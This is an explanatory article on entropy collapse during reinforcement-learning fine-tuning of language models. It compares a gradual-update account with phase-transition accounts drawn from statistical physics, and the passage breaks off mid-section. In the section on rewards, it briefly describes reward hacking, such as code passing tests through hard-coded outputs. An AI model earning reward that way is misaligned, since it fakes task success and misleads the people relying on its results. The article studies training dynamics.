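# Is the collapse of policy entropy in reinforcement learning fine-tuning a phase transition?

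## Policy entropy and phase transitions: the basic ideas

Policy entropy measures how widely a language model spreads its probability over the possible next words of its answer. Reinforcement learning fine-tuning samples a model's answers, scores them and makes the well-scored ones more probable. Early in this training, policy entropy often drops steeply and then stays low, which researchers call entropy collapse. Some describe the collapse as a phase transition, like water boiling or a heated magnet losing its magnetism. Others regard it as a smooth and predictable consequence of the rule used to update the model. They disagree partly about what happens in training runs and partly about what "phase transition" implies, so understanding both accounts requires some vocabulary from reinforcement learning and statistical physics.

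### The policy and its entropy

A language model writes its response one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position the network computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, the token's logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

π(a | s) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b))

Here s is the prompt together with everything written so far, z(a) is the logit of token a, and the sum runs over all tokens b in the vocabulary. If there were only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Many samplers first divide the logits by a number called the sampling temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the same logits give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The sampler draws one token and appends it to the text, and the computation starts again. The distribution π is the policy. The policy's probability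 for a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can yield different responses.

How different they are depends on the shape of the distribution, and entropy puts a number on the shape:

H(s) = −Σ π(a | s) ln π(a | s)

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. With four possible tokens, a peaked distribution that gives one token a probability of 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each has an entropy of 0.17 nats. A flat distribution, with 0.25 on each token, has an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39 nats. Exponentiating the entropy gives the effective number of choices, which is 1.2 for the peaked distribution and 4 for the flat one.

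Policy entropy is the average of H(s) over the positions in the model's own sampled responses to a set of prompts. Papers take this average in slightly different ways. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) averages within each response first and then across responses, which gives every response equal weight. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) pools the tokens of all the responses to a prompt, so longer responses count for more. If a response of 100 tokens averages 0.1 nats and one of 900 tokens averages 0.3, the first method gives 0.20 and the second 0.28. Comparing absolute figures across papers is therefore a little risky, though either method will show a fall to zero.

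With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, entropy can reach at most 11.5 nats at each position, but real averages are far lower. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the seven-billion-parameter mathematics model that Xu and colleagues trained, began at about 0.25 nats. Whole responses can still vary a great deal because the entropies of successive positions add up, so 1,000 tokens at 0.25 nats each make 250 nats. Taricco (2026) points out in a review, *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that low token entropy can accompany confident reasoning as well as premature collapse or overfitting.

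### One update of the policy

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the final answer to a mathematics problem, or runs tests on code, and rewards the response if it passes. Training aims to raise the average reward over the training prompts. It does this using the advantage, which measures how much better than average a response or a token scored. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

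It is hard to know what "average" is for a given prompt. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops this network and compares each response with others to the same prompt. One round of GRPO goes as follows.

1. The trainer stores a copy of the current policy, the "old policy", and picks a batch of prompts.
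2. The old policy generates a group of responses to each prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question, Xu and colleagues 8.
3. A verifier scores each response, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. (The original experiments used a trained reward model at this step.)
4. The trainer subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the advantage, and every token in a response receives the same value.
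5. An optimizer adjusts the network's weights so that tokens with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less so. A clipping rule limits the size of the step. With the common bound of 0.2, the objective offers no further gain from raising a token once its probability has reached 1.2 times its old value, or from lowering it past 0.8 times.
6. The updated model becomes the current policy, and the next round begins.

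Some trainers make several weight updates on each batch of responses before sampling the next. Xu and colleagues made eight in their standard GRPO runs, while *DeepSeekMath* used one.

Suppose that two of the eight responses in a group are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If six are correct, each correct response has +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. Rare successes are therefore strongly reinforced, and rare failures are strongly discouraged. Scoring responses +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, as Hao and colleagues do, gives the same advantages because the normalization removes the scale. When all eight responses are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt in that round. *Reinforcement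 Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) links the large groups common in GRPO to the fact that a response's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group.

Many trainers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They keep a frozen copy of that model, the reference model, and subtract from the objective a multiple of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions,

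KL = Σ π(a | s) ln [π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)]

which is zero when the current policy and the reference agree and grows as they part. In practice the trainer estimates it from the sampled tokens alone. With ρ for the ratio of the reference probability to the current one, *DeepSeekMath* uses the estimate ρ − ln ρ − 1. A token that has gone from a probability of 0.5 in the reference model to 0.9 now contributes 0.14, and the coefficient of 0.04 in those experiments shrinks that to less than 0.006. The penalty was evidently meant as a light restraint. Hao and colleagues leave it out altogether and cite work in which omission gave better performance and broader exploration, so the presence or absence of a KL penalty is one of the things to check before comparing two entropy curves.

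### What the reward measures

A verifier needs to know the right answer. Label-free reinforcement learning dispenses with it and derives the reward from the model's own output. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, sort the rewards of this type into two families. One family rewards agreement: the trainer samples several responses, takes the most common final answer, and gives a reward of 1 to every response that ends with it. If five responses of eight conclude "12" and three conclude "15", the five earn the reward, and they earn it even if the answer is 15. The other family rewards confidence, for instance by paying the model the negative of its own average token entropy:

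r(x, y) = −(1/|y|) Σ H(s)

where x is the prompt, y the response, |y| the response's length in tokens, and the sum runs over its positions. Under this last reward a low entropy is the very thing that training aims at. Under a verifiable reward nothing in the objective mentions entropy, and a fall is a side effect that wants an explanation. An account of collapse that fits one setting may for that reason fail in the other.

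In both settings, the proxy reward is the score used in training, and the true reward is the quality that the score is meant to measure. For the majority vote, the proxy is agreement and the true reward is correctness. A verifier is a much better proxy, but it is still imperfect. A program can pass every test because its author hard-coded the expected outputs, and an answer can be right despite faulty reasoning. Reward exploitation, or reward hacking, means earning a high proxy reward without doing the intended task.

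The variety of a model's responses has a practical value that average accuracy does not capture, and pass@k is the usual measure of it: the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If each response to a problem is correct with probability p, independently of the rest, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Two models that both answer correctly 20% of the time can have very different pass@8 scores. If the first has a 20% chance on every problem, its pass@8 is 83%. If the second always gives the same answer to a given problem and is right on a fifth of the problems, its pass@8 is 20%, because seven more samples add nothing. *DeepSeekMath* reported an early finding of this sort from a seven-billion-parameter model. On two sets of mathematics problems, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the majority answer but left pass@k unchanged. The paper interpreted this to mean that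 training had moved the model toward correct responses already within its reach and had added little fundamental ability.

Entropy collapse is a fall of policy entropy to near zero during training, after which sampled responses hardly differ. In the GRPO run of Xu and colleagues, the steep part of the fall took about 50 training steps. Researchers worry about collapse because, as Hao and colleagues explain, a model that keeps producing the same reasoning stops discovering solutions. Training also stagnates, because the advantages computed from near-identical responses no longer separate good responses from bad ones.

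### What a phase transition is

In physics, a phase transition occurs when a large system changes from one kind of behavior to another as a control parameter, such as temperature or pressure, passes a particular value. Physicists track the change with an order parameter, which is zero in one phase and nonzero in the other. For a magnet, the order parameter is the magnetization, the degree to which its atomic magnets point the same way.

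Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, distinguishes two kinds of phase transition. At a first-order transition, the order parameter jumps. For example, water at its boiling point changes abruptly from a dense liquid to a thin vapor. At a continuous transition, the order parameter grows from zero without a jump, though its curve may be extremely steep at the threshold. This curve differs from an ordinary smooth curve because it has a singularity, a point where a curve or one of its derivatives is discontinuous or becomes infinite.

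In Kadanoff's phase diagram of water, the line of boiling points ends at a critical point. One can turn liquid water into vapor without crossing any transition by raising the pressure and temperature to go around that point. The initial liquid and final vapor are as different as they would be if the water had boiled, so a large difference between two states does not establish that a transition lies on the path between them.

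Some transitions also show hysteresis, meaning that the threshold for entering a state differs from the threshold for leaving it. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) gives the example of lakes, which can be clear or turbid under the same conditions, depending on their history. Restoring a turbid lake usually requires reducing its nutrient load well below the level at which it became turbid. The review also explains critical slowing down. After a small disturbance, a stable system returns to its original state at some rate |λ|, which takes a time of about 1/|λ|. As the state gets closer to losing its stability, |λ| goes to zero and recovery takes longer and longer.

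### The Curie-Weiss magnet

The Curie-Weiss model of a magnet shows all of these things and is simple enough to work out by hand. It consists of N atomic magnets, or spins, each pointing up (+1) or down (−1). Every spin interacts with every other, and alignment lowers the energy. The magnetization m is the average of the spins, so it lies between −1 and +1.

A single spin in a magnetic field of strength h, at temperature T, points up or down with probabilities proportional to exp(h/T) and exp(−h/T). This is the softmax formula with two options, whose logits are h/T and −h/T. The average value of the spin is tanh(h/T), where tanh is an S-shaped function that passes through zero with slope 1 and flattens out toward −1 and +1. As the field rises, the average rises smoothly, without any sudden change.

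Now let the field on each spin come from the others. In a mean-field model each part responds only to the average of all the rest, so m takes the place of h:

m = tanh(m/T)

In the equation m = tanh(m/T), the magnetization m appears on both sides because each spin helps produce the field that aligns the others. The units are chosen so that the threshold falls at T = 1. One solution is always m = 0, with as many spins up as down, and whether there are others depends on the temperature T. At T = 1.1, substituting m = 0.1 into the right-hand side gives 0.091, and feeding each result back in brings the value down to 0. At T = 0.9, the same starting value gives 0.111, and repetition raises it to about 0.525, where it stops. At T = 0.5, it stops at about 0.96. *Curie-Weiss magnet* (Kochmański, Paszkiewicz and Wolski, 2013) shows this graphically. The line y = m and the curve y = tanh(m/T) cross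 only at zero if the curve's slope there, 1/T, is below 1. If the slope is above 1, they also cross at two other points, +m and −m, and the solution at zero becomes unstable.

Temperature is the control parameter here, m is the order parameter, and the transition at T = 1 is continuous. Just below the threshold, m is approximately √(3(1 − T)). The slope of this curve is infinite at the threshold, and m is already 0.17 at a temperature 1% below it, so someone who measured m only at widely spaced temperatures could easily mistake the transition for a jump.

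| Temperature T | Magnetization m | Entropy per spin (nats) | Return time (sweeps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0 | 0.69 | 2 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.69 | 11 |
| 1.01 | 0 | 0.69 | 101 |
| 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 0.525 | 0.55 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 1.2 |

The third column gives the same Shannon entropy, applied to a spin with two options. It equals ln 2 down to the threshold and then declines without a jump. Because this entropy is far from zero in the disordered phase, physicists use the magnetization, not the entropy, as a magnet's order parameter. This doesn't settle whether policy entropy can serve as an order parameter for a language model.

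The last column shows critical slowing down. Calculating it requires a rule for how the spins change over time. *Glauber dynamics for the mean-field Ising model* (Levin, Luczak and Peres, 2007) studies a standard rule in which each step picks a spin at random and redraws its direction with probabilities set by the other spins. Each step changes the magnetization m by about (tanh(m/T) − m)/N on average. With N steps per sweep, a small disturbance decays at a rate of 1 − (1 − m²)/T per sweep, where m is now the equilibrium magnetization. The return time is the inverse of this rate. It rises from 2 sweeps at T = 2 to 101 at T = 1.01, then falls again below T = 1.

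Varying a magnetic field can produce the other kind of transition. With an outside field h, the equation becomes m = tanh((m + h)/T). Suppose the temperature is fixed at 0.5 and the magnet starts out pointing down. As the upward field increases from zero, the magnetization stays negative even though pointing up now has lower energy, because small disturbances still die away. At h = 0.27 that state ceases to exist, and m jumps from −0.71 to +0.99. When the field is reversed, the magnet stays up until h = −0.27. This is called hysteresis, and between the two thresholds the direction of the magnet depends on its past. Kochmański and colleagues derive a formula for the threshold field, which in these units is √(1 − T) − T artanh √(1 − T), where artanh is the inverse of tanh. The range between the thresholds shrinks to ±0.02 at T = 0.9 and closes at T = 1. *Lee-Yang theory of the Curie-Weiss model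 and its rare fluctuations* (2020) states that the Curie-Weiss transition is continuous in temperature but, below the critical temperature, first-order in the field. The kind of transition a system has can therefore depend on which parameter is varied.

### Why a finite system shows only a rounded change

All of this holds exactly only for infinitely many spins. Kadanoff explains that a system's thermodynamic quantities come from a sum of exponentials, one for each arrangement of its parts. A finite system has finitely many arrangements, and a finite sum of exponentials is smooth, so it cannot contain a jump or a kink. Strictly speaking, no finite system undergoes a phase transition. Instead, the change gets steeper as the system grows, until it is indistinguishable from a sudden one.

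The rounding is easy to see at T = 1, where the infinite magnet has m = 0. In a finite magnet at that temperature, the probability of a given m is nearly proportional to exp(−Nm⁴/12). The typical size of m is about 0.34 with 100 spins, 0.11 with 10,000 and 0.03 with a million. *Subsystem Symmetries and Fracton Models in Quantum Error Correction* (2026), which reviews the theory, adds that finite size both shifts and blurs the apparent threshold, and that the rounding follows different laws at the two kinds of transition. At first-order transitions, finite-size effects usually scale with the volume of the system or with the area of the boundary between phases.

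The magnet's size also affects how long its starting arrangement matters. Levin and colleagues proved that the number of single-spin steps before it stops mattering grows as N log N above the critical temperature, as N^(3/2) at the critical temperature, and at least exponentially in N below it, where the whole magnet must switch from up to down. Whether a finite magnet shows hysteresis therefore depends on how long the experimenter waits. A small magnet will eventually flip without a field, but a large one will not flip in any time an experimenter could wait.

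The mean-field equation m = tanh(m/T) does not contain the number of spins, N, so it gives a sharp threshold even for a system of ten spins, which does not have one. Kadanoff regards this as "a grave failure of mean field theory". The theory also predicts a transition for a chain of spins in which each interacts only with its two neighbors, although such a chain has no transition at any temperature above absolute zero. A sharp threshold in a mean-field model of training is in this respect a prediction about a limit, and researchers need to check how close a real run comes to that limit.

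### Four tests for a claimed transition

The physics suggests four tests for the claim that the collapse of policy entropy is a phase transition in this sense, rather than a steep but ordinary decline.

The first test is whether anyone varied a control parameter. In fine-tuning, candidates include the coefficient of the KL penalty, the learning rate and the number of problems in the training set. The experimenter fixes a value, trains until the entropy settles, and repeats the run at other values. The claim of a phase transition is then about the plot of final entropy against the control parameter. The number of training steps cannot serve as the control parameter, because it only measures time, and a system can change over time without a phase transition. For example, a magnet at T = 2, far above its threshold, loses half its magnetization every 1.4 sweeps after a strong field is switched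 off. The control parameter also should not change too fast. *Tipping points and cascading transitions* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple climate model to show that a system can leave a stable state merely because conditions change faster than it can follow, while that state still exists.

A real transition also gets narrower as the system grows, while a smooth response keeps its width. The size of a magnet is its number of spins, but the size of a language model is much less obvious. Anyone who claims a transition has to say what N is, such as the number of training problems, the number of parameters or the length of the responses. They then have to measure the width of the change at several values of N, because a steep curve at one size could be either a transition or a smooth response.

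Testing for hysteresis can help distinguish a first-order transition from a continuous one. The experimenter moves the control parameter past the threshold and then back, starting at each setting from the model trained at the previous one. Hysteresis means that entropy recovers at a different parameter value from the one at which it collapsed, which favors a first-order transition, whereas entropy that retraces its path favors a continuous transition or none. The parameter has to change slowly, because any system lags behind a fast change. The gap between the two values therefore counts as evidence only if it persists when the model is trained for longer at each setting.

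The last test is whether the policy recovers from disturbances more slowly near the threshold. One can disturb the policy a little, for example with a few updates on other data, and time its return at settings closer and closer to the supposed threshold. Even without a deliberate disturbance, fluctuations may grow larger and last longer. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes treat such signs as necessary for an approaching loss of stability but insufficient to prove it, since they can also precede changes that are not abrupt. The signs may not appear when a random fluctuation moves the system from one stable state to another, or when the parameter changes too fast. Their absence would therefore be evidence against a gradual loss of stability, but would not rule out a jump that happened in either of those ways.

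## The view that entropy is spent gradually and predictably

The ordinary update rule may be enough to explain a steep fall in entropy, without a critical point. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made the most influential case for this view in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. They measured the fall in a wide range of models, fitted a formula that links entropy to accuracy, and traced the fall to the mathematics of a single update.

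### The entropy-accuracy curve

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from four families, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and coding problems with verifiable rewards. By default they used no KL penalty and the common clipping bound of 0.2. In every run, entropy dropped sharply at the start and then declined slowly toward zero, while accuracy on validation problems rose quickly and leveled off. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, 94% of the fall and 93% of the gain had occurred.

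The two percentages stay close together, and a simple formula captures the relationship:

R = −a exp(H) + b

Here R is the validation accuracy, H is the policy entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and training set. Since exp(H) is the effective number of choices per token, the formula makes accuracy a linear function of that number. If entropy starts at 0.3 nats, or 1.35 effective choices, and falls by 73%, 1.08 effective choices remain. That is 76% of the way to 1, so the formula predicts 76% of the possible gain in accuracy. Predicted accuracy reaches its maximum, b − a, when entropy reaches zero.

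Cui and colleagues also used the formula to forecast the accuracy of the Qwen2.5 models. They fitted a and b to the first 36 training steps, then predicted accuracy over the next 200 from the entropy. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding. Three training algorithms that estimate advantages differently gave the same curve for one of these models, and a and b varied smoothly with model size.

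The regularity is impressive, but the forecast is a weaker test than it looks. The 36 steps were 15% of the run, and the average run had lost 73% of its entropy little more than 8% of the way through, so the forecast mostly covered the slow tail of the decline. The formula also leaves out time, so if entropy had jumped from one value to another, the points before and after the jump could still lie on the same curve.

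The exponential curve seems to describe what happens when nobody intervenes to control entropy, and a model does not have to follow it to gain accuracy. Cui and colleagues note that other researchers saw different entropy patterns with other models and data, and they do not regard the relationship as universal. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) kept a model's entropy near its starting value by adding an adjustable entropy bonus to the objective. Accuracy on a mathematics competition still rose, and it ended higher than in the run whose entropy collapsed. During training, the rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy was −0.89 on a coding benchmark but between −0.15 and +0.09 on four of five mathematics benchmarks.

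### How one update changes entropy

The second part of the case is a derivation that Cui and colleagues adapted from Jiacai Liu's work. Suppose an update changes the logit of each token a by a small amount δ(a), and let δ̄ be the average of these changes, weighted by the tokens' probabilities.

1. The softmax function converts the changes in the logits into changes in probability: Δπ(a) = π(a)(δ(a) − δ̄). A token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average.
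2. To first order, entropy changes by −Σ Δπ(a) ln π(a). A second term drops out because the changes in probability add up to zero.
3. Substituting the first expression into the second gives −Σ π(a)(δ(a) − δ̄) ln π(a), which is minus the covariance of the log-probability and the change in the logit.

When an update mostly raises the logits of tokens that were already probable, the covariance is positive, so entropy falls.

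The size of δ(a) depends on the algorithm. An ordinary policy gradient measures a step by how far it moves the parameters, and a natural policy gradient by how far it moves the probabilities. With step size η and advantage A(a), the natural gradient changes each logit by ηA(a). The ordinary gradient changes it by ηπ(a)A(a), where the extra factor π(a) appears because improbable tokens seldom turn up in the samples. The changes in entropy are then

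ΔH ≈ −η Cov(ln π(a), A(a)) for the natural gradient, and

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(ln π(a), π(a)A(a)) for the ordinary gradient.

People rarely train language models with the natural gradient because it takes too long to compute. Cui and colleagues still apply its simpler formula to PPO-style training, which, like the natural gradient, limits how far the probabilities move.

If three possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.80 nats. When only the first token gets a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.7 and the advantages are +0.3, −0.7 and −0.7. Their covariance with the log-probabilities (−0.36, −1.61 and −2.30) is 0.31, so entropy changes by −0.31η under the natural gradient. When only the third token gets the reward, the advantages are −0.1, −0.1 and +0.9, the covariance is −0.15, and entropy rises by 0.15η. Under the ordinary gradient, entropy changes by −0.10η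 in the first case and +0.03η in the second.

Repeating the first of these updates collapses the entropy completely. Each natural-gradient update multiplies the odds of the first token against the other two by exp(η), so the result depends only on the sum of the step sizes so far.

| Sum of step sizes | Probability of first token | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
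| 2 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.992 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.999 | 0.01 |

Entropy falls fast at first and then flattens near zero, much as it does in real runs, but there is no critical point. Halving the step size only makes the same curve take twice as many updates. A KL penalty doesn't create a threshold either. With a penalty of strength β toward the starting policy, the best policy is the one in the table at a sum of 1/β. The final entropy is 0.48 nats for β = 1, 0.25 for β = 0.5 and 0.05 for β = 0.25, and it varies smoothly in between. So for a single position with a fixed reward, final entropy has no singularity as a function of the control parameter β.

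Real runs flatten out for a similar reason. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites a theoretical result that policy entropy limits the size of the policy gradient, so updates shrink as entropy falls. In one experiment from *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), GRPO had lost most of its entropy after about 175 steps, and its test score stopped improving at about the same point.

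### Why the falls outweigh the rises

Since some updates raise entropy, the derivation alone does not explain why the total goes down. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, examined what happens when an update changes the logit of one token by ε:

ΔH ≈ −ε π(a)(H + ln π(a))

Raising the logit lowers entropy if π(a) is greater than exp(−H), which is 1 divided by the effective number of choices. In the three-token example this boundary is 0.45, so raising the second token would increase entropy just as raising the third does. Lowering a logit has the opposite effect. Hao and colleagues reached the same four combinations:

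| | Probable token | Improbable token |
|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Negative advantage | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

The boundary between "probable" and "improbable" applies to one token in one update, and is not a critical point of the training run. Wang and colleagues tested the predicted direction of the entropy change by training Qwen2.5 models on selected tokens only. Entropy fell when they kept only the probable tokens from correct responses, and rose when they kept only the improbable ones. With wrong responses, the results were reversed.

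The model samples probable tokens more often, but updates on improbable tokens change entropy more, and Wang and colleagues proved that the two effects exactly balance. In GRPO, an update on a sampled token also shifts the logits of the others, which changes the numbers a little. If every token in the example has an advantage of +1, sampling the first token lowers entropy by 0.14 times the step size, while sampling the second or third raises it by 0.33 or 0.32 times the step size. The model samples the first token 70% of the time, so the average change is zero. To first order, entropy therefore drifts downward only if probable tokens also tend to have higher advantages.

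They usually do, because a model that is competent at a task gives more probability to correct answers than to wrong ones. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed positive throughout a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B. It was largest early on, when entropy was falling fastest, and larger for easy prompts than for hard ones. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that Qwen3-4B-Base consistently gave higher likelihoods to its correct responses. The paper argues that this is why entropy falls under GRPO even though the advantages in each group average zero, and calls collapse "a predictable consequence of advantage-weighted updates".

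First-order theory accounts well for the direction of the overall trend in entropy, but much less well for changes at individual tokens. Cui and colleagues averaged over whole batches, and their covariance rose and fell with the measured loss of entropy. Hao and colleagues compared the same covariance estimate with measured changes token by token and found a correlation no higher than 0.05 in any of three models. Their own formula, which accounts for clipping and for differences in entropy between positions, achieved correlations of about 0.4.

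Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, combined the advantage and the probability into one signed score, the entropy polarity, which is positive for updates expected to raise entropy. A small fraction of updates accounted for a large share of the total effect on entropy. Training only on updates with negative polarity improved reward early but reduced entropy quickly, while training only on those with positive polarity preserved entropy but weakened learning. The updates that lower entropy are thus largely the ones that improve reward, so trainers cannot simply remove them.

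### What speeds up or slows down the fall

If collapse results from an imbalance between updates, changing that balance should change how entropy falls. Jin and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under many settings. The table gives each trained model's reported entropy and average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. Before training, accuracy was 20.4%.

| Setting | Entropy (nats) | Accuracy (%) |
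|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, 1 update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 |
| Standard GRPO, 2 updates per batch | 0.023 | 44.8 |
| Standard GRPO, 4 updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0 |
| Upper clipping limit raised from 1.2 to 1.28 | 0.539 | 44.0 |
| Lower clipping limit reduced from 0.8 to 0.72 | 0.016 | 43.9 |
| Lower clipping limit raised from 0.8 to 0.88 | 0.047 | 42.2 |
| No clipping | 0.067 | 45.0 |
| Adjustable entropy bonus, target 0.37 | 0.309 | 45.4 |
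| Only tokens with zero or positive advantage | 0.015 | 42.3 |
| Only tokens with zero or negative advantage | 0.884 | 42.7 |

The clipping limits mainly affect improbable tokens. If the upper limit is 1.2 times a token's old probability, a token at 0.01 reaches it on rising to 0.012, but a token at 0.9 never can, because it would need a probability of 1.08. The upper limit therefore blocks many of the updates that would raise entropy, and a higher limit lets more of them through. The lower limit mostly stops improbable tokens from becoming even less probable, which would lower entropy, so relaxing it makes collapse worse. Xu and colleagues confirmed this by adding up the estimated entropy changes of the clipped tokens. The total was typically positive for tokens at the upper limit and negative for those at the lower one.

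The second cause that Jin and colleagues identified is the reuse of old samples. After the first update on a batch, the remaining updates use responses that a slightly older policy generated. More updates per batch made entropy fall faster under standard clipping and rise faster with the raised upper limit, so reuse amplifies a trend that already exists. Xu and colleagues found almost the same collapse with one update per batch as with eight, but they used a learning rate 2.83 times as high for the single-update runs, which probably offset much of the effect of making fewer updates.

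The third cause is a lack of variety in the training data. Jin and colleagues drew subsets from a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, either at random or from clusters of similar problems. Smaller subsets led to lower entropy, and clustered subsets generally led to lower entropy than random ones of the same size. Yet a model trained on 616 clustered problems performed about as well as one trained on the full set. The number of problems is one candidate control parameter for a phase transition, but comparing a few subsets does not show whether its effect on entropy has a threshold.

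Across all the settings in the table, entropy varies by a factor of about 60 while accuracy stays between 42% and 45.4%. This is hard to reconcile with a strict exchange of entropy for accuracy. It fits much better with the idea that the fall in entropy is a side effect of the update rule and its size depends on details the trainer can choose.

### Steering the fall

Several groups have controlled entropy deliberately. Cui and colleagues found that the 0.02% of tokens with the highest covariances averaged 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Their Clip-Cov method excludes a random selection of high-covariance tokens from the update, about 2 in every 10,000 tokens overall. A second method, KL-Cov, penalizes changes to the tokens with the highest covariances. After entropy had leveled off under standard GRPO, it was still more than ten times as high under KL-Cov. For the 32-billion-parameter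 model, average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 45.8% to 50.3% with Clip-Cov and 52.2% with KL-Cov. Changing the share of excluded tokens or the strength of the penalty moved the entropy curve up or down.

Li and colleagues made entropy follow a preset schedule. Their method, Entrocraft, compares each batch's entropy with a target range. If entropy is too low, the trainer discards responses with positive advantages, and if it is too high, the trainer discards those with negative advantages. They compared three schedules on Qwen3-4B-Base. A constant target of 0.5 became unstable after about 200,000 training samples, because the model by then answered most problems correctly and few wrong responses remained to push entropy back up. Schedules that gradually lowered the target from 0.6–0.7 to 0.1–0.2 stayed stable, and a linear decline worked best. After 400,000 samples, accuracy on the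 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination was 16.2%, compared with 9.4% for standard GRPO.

These experiments are good evidence for the mechanism, because they alter the updates that drive entropy change in the theory and get the predicted result. They also show that entropy need not collapse early in training. They are weaker evidence against a phase transition. Entrocraft corrects any departure from the target within a few steps, so entropy never settles at the level it would reach without control. The experiments therefore don't rule out an abrupt transition when entropy is left uncontrolled.

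### What a smooth fall leaves open

A smooth decline in entropy over time cannot settle whether the collapse is a phase transition. A large Curie-Weiss magnet just below its threshold temperature also magnetizes smoothly, and an observer could forecast the rest of this growth from a curve fitted to the early part without learning that the threshold exists. Cui and colleagues compared many models, but they mostly trained them under similar conditions, on thousands of varied problems with no KL penalty, so a threshold could exist at settings they did not explore.

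A related limitation of the covariance formula is that it gives the next change in entropy only once the advantages are known, and the advantages depend on the policy. In the three-token example the reward was fixed, so there was no feedback. But in label-free reinforcement learning, the model's majority answer determines the reward. A small shift in the policy can then change which answer is rewarded, and this can reinforce the shift through the same kind of feedback that causes the magnet's transition.

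The derivation also treats every logit as a separate parameter, so training on one prompt cannot affect another. In a real network, all prompts share the same weights. Li and colleagues avoid this assumption, but their result requires measuring how an update changed the probabilities of the other tokens. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and argue that the effects of single tokens dominate at small learning rates, as their experiments suggest. Even so, a theory that leaves out interactions between prompts cannot rule out a transition caused by them.

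The same first-order analysis can even produce a threshold. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *STARE*, considered multiplying the advantages of improbable tokens in correct responses by a weight W. They derived a critical weight at which the expected change in entropy switches from negative to positive:

W* = 1 + Λ/Γ

Λ measures how far the entropy-lowering updates outweigh the others, and Γ measures the total entropy-raising effect of the tokens that receive the extra weight. If Λ is 1 and Γ is 20, the critical weight is 1.05. When W is below the critical weight, entropy falls, improbable tokens become rarer in the samples, Γ shrinks, and the critical weight rises further above W. When W is above it, these changes reverse. A small difference in W could therefore lead to very different final entropies, although the change at each step would be smooth.

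Cui and colleagues' own experiments with an entropy bonus hint at such sensitivity. Coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, 0.005 kept entropy stable, and 0.01 made it explode. The change between 0.005 and 0.01 could be a steep but ordinary response or a threshold, and distinguishing the two would require runs at several coefficients in that range.

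## The view that collapse is a sudden jump without warning

A policy that strengthens whatever it already favors is in a feedback loop. In *Entropy Collapse*, Truong and Truong (2025) argue that such loops end in a first-order phase transition. They base their order parameter on entropy and intend the theory to cover language models, economies and biological populations. In the first version of the paper, they located the threshold by simulation. In a March 2026 revision, they gave an exact formula for it and added that entropy jumps there without warning. There seems to be no published reply to the paper, but its equations are simple enough to check by hand.

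### The power map

The model tracks a probability distribution P over N states, which might be words, responses or strategies. Each round changes P in three steps.

1. Raise every probability to a power α, which sets the strength of the feedback.
2. Divide by the total, so that the probabilities again add up to 1.
3. Shrink the result by a factor of 1 − β and add β/N to every state. This is the novelty, a fixed share β spread evenly over all the states.

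In one line,

P_new(s) = (1 − β) P(s)^α / Σ P(r)^α + β/N

where the sum runs over all states r. With α = 2 and β = 0.03, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.89, 0.08 and 0.03 after one round. The power favors the leader, and the novelty keeps the others from vanishing.

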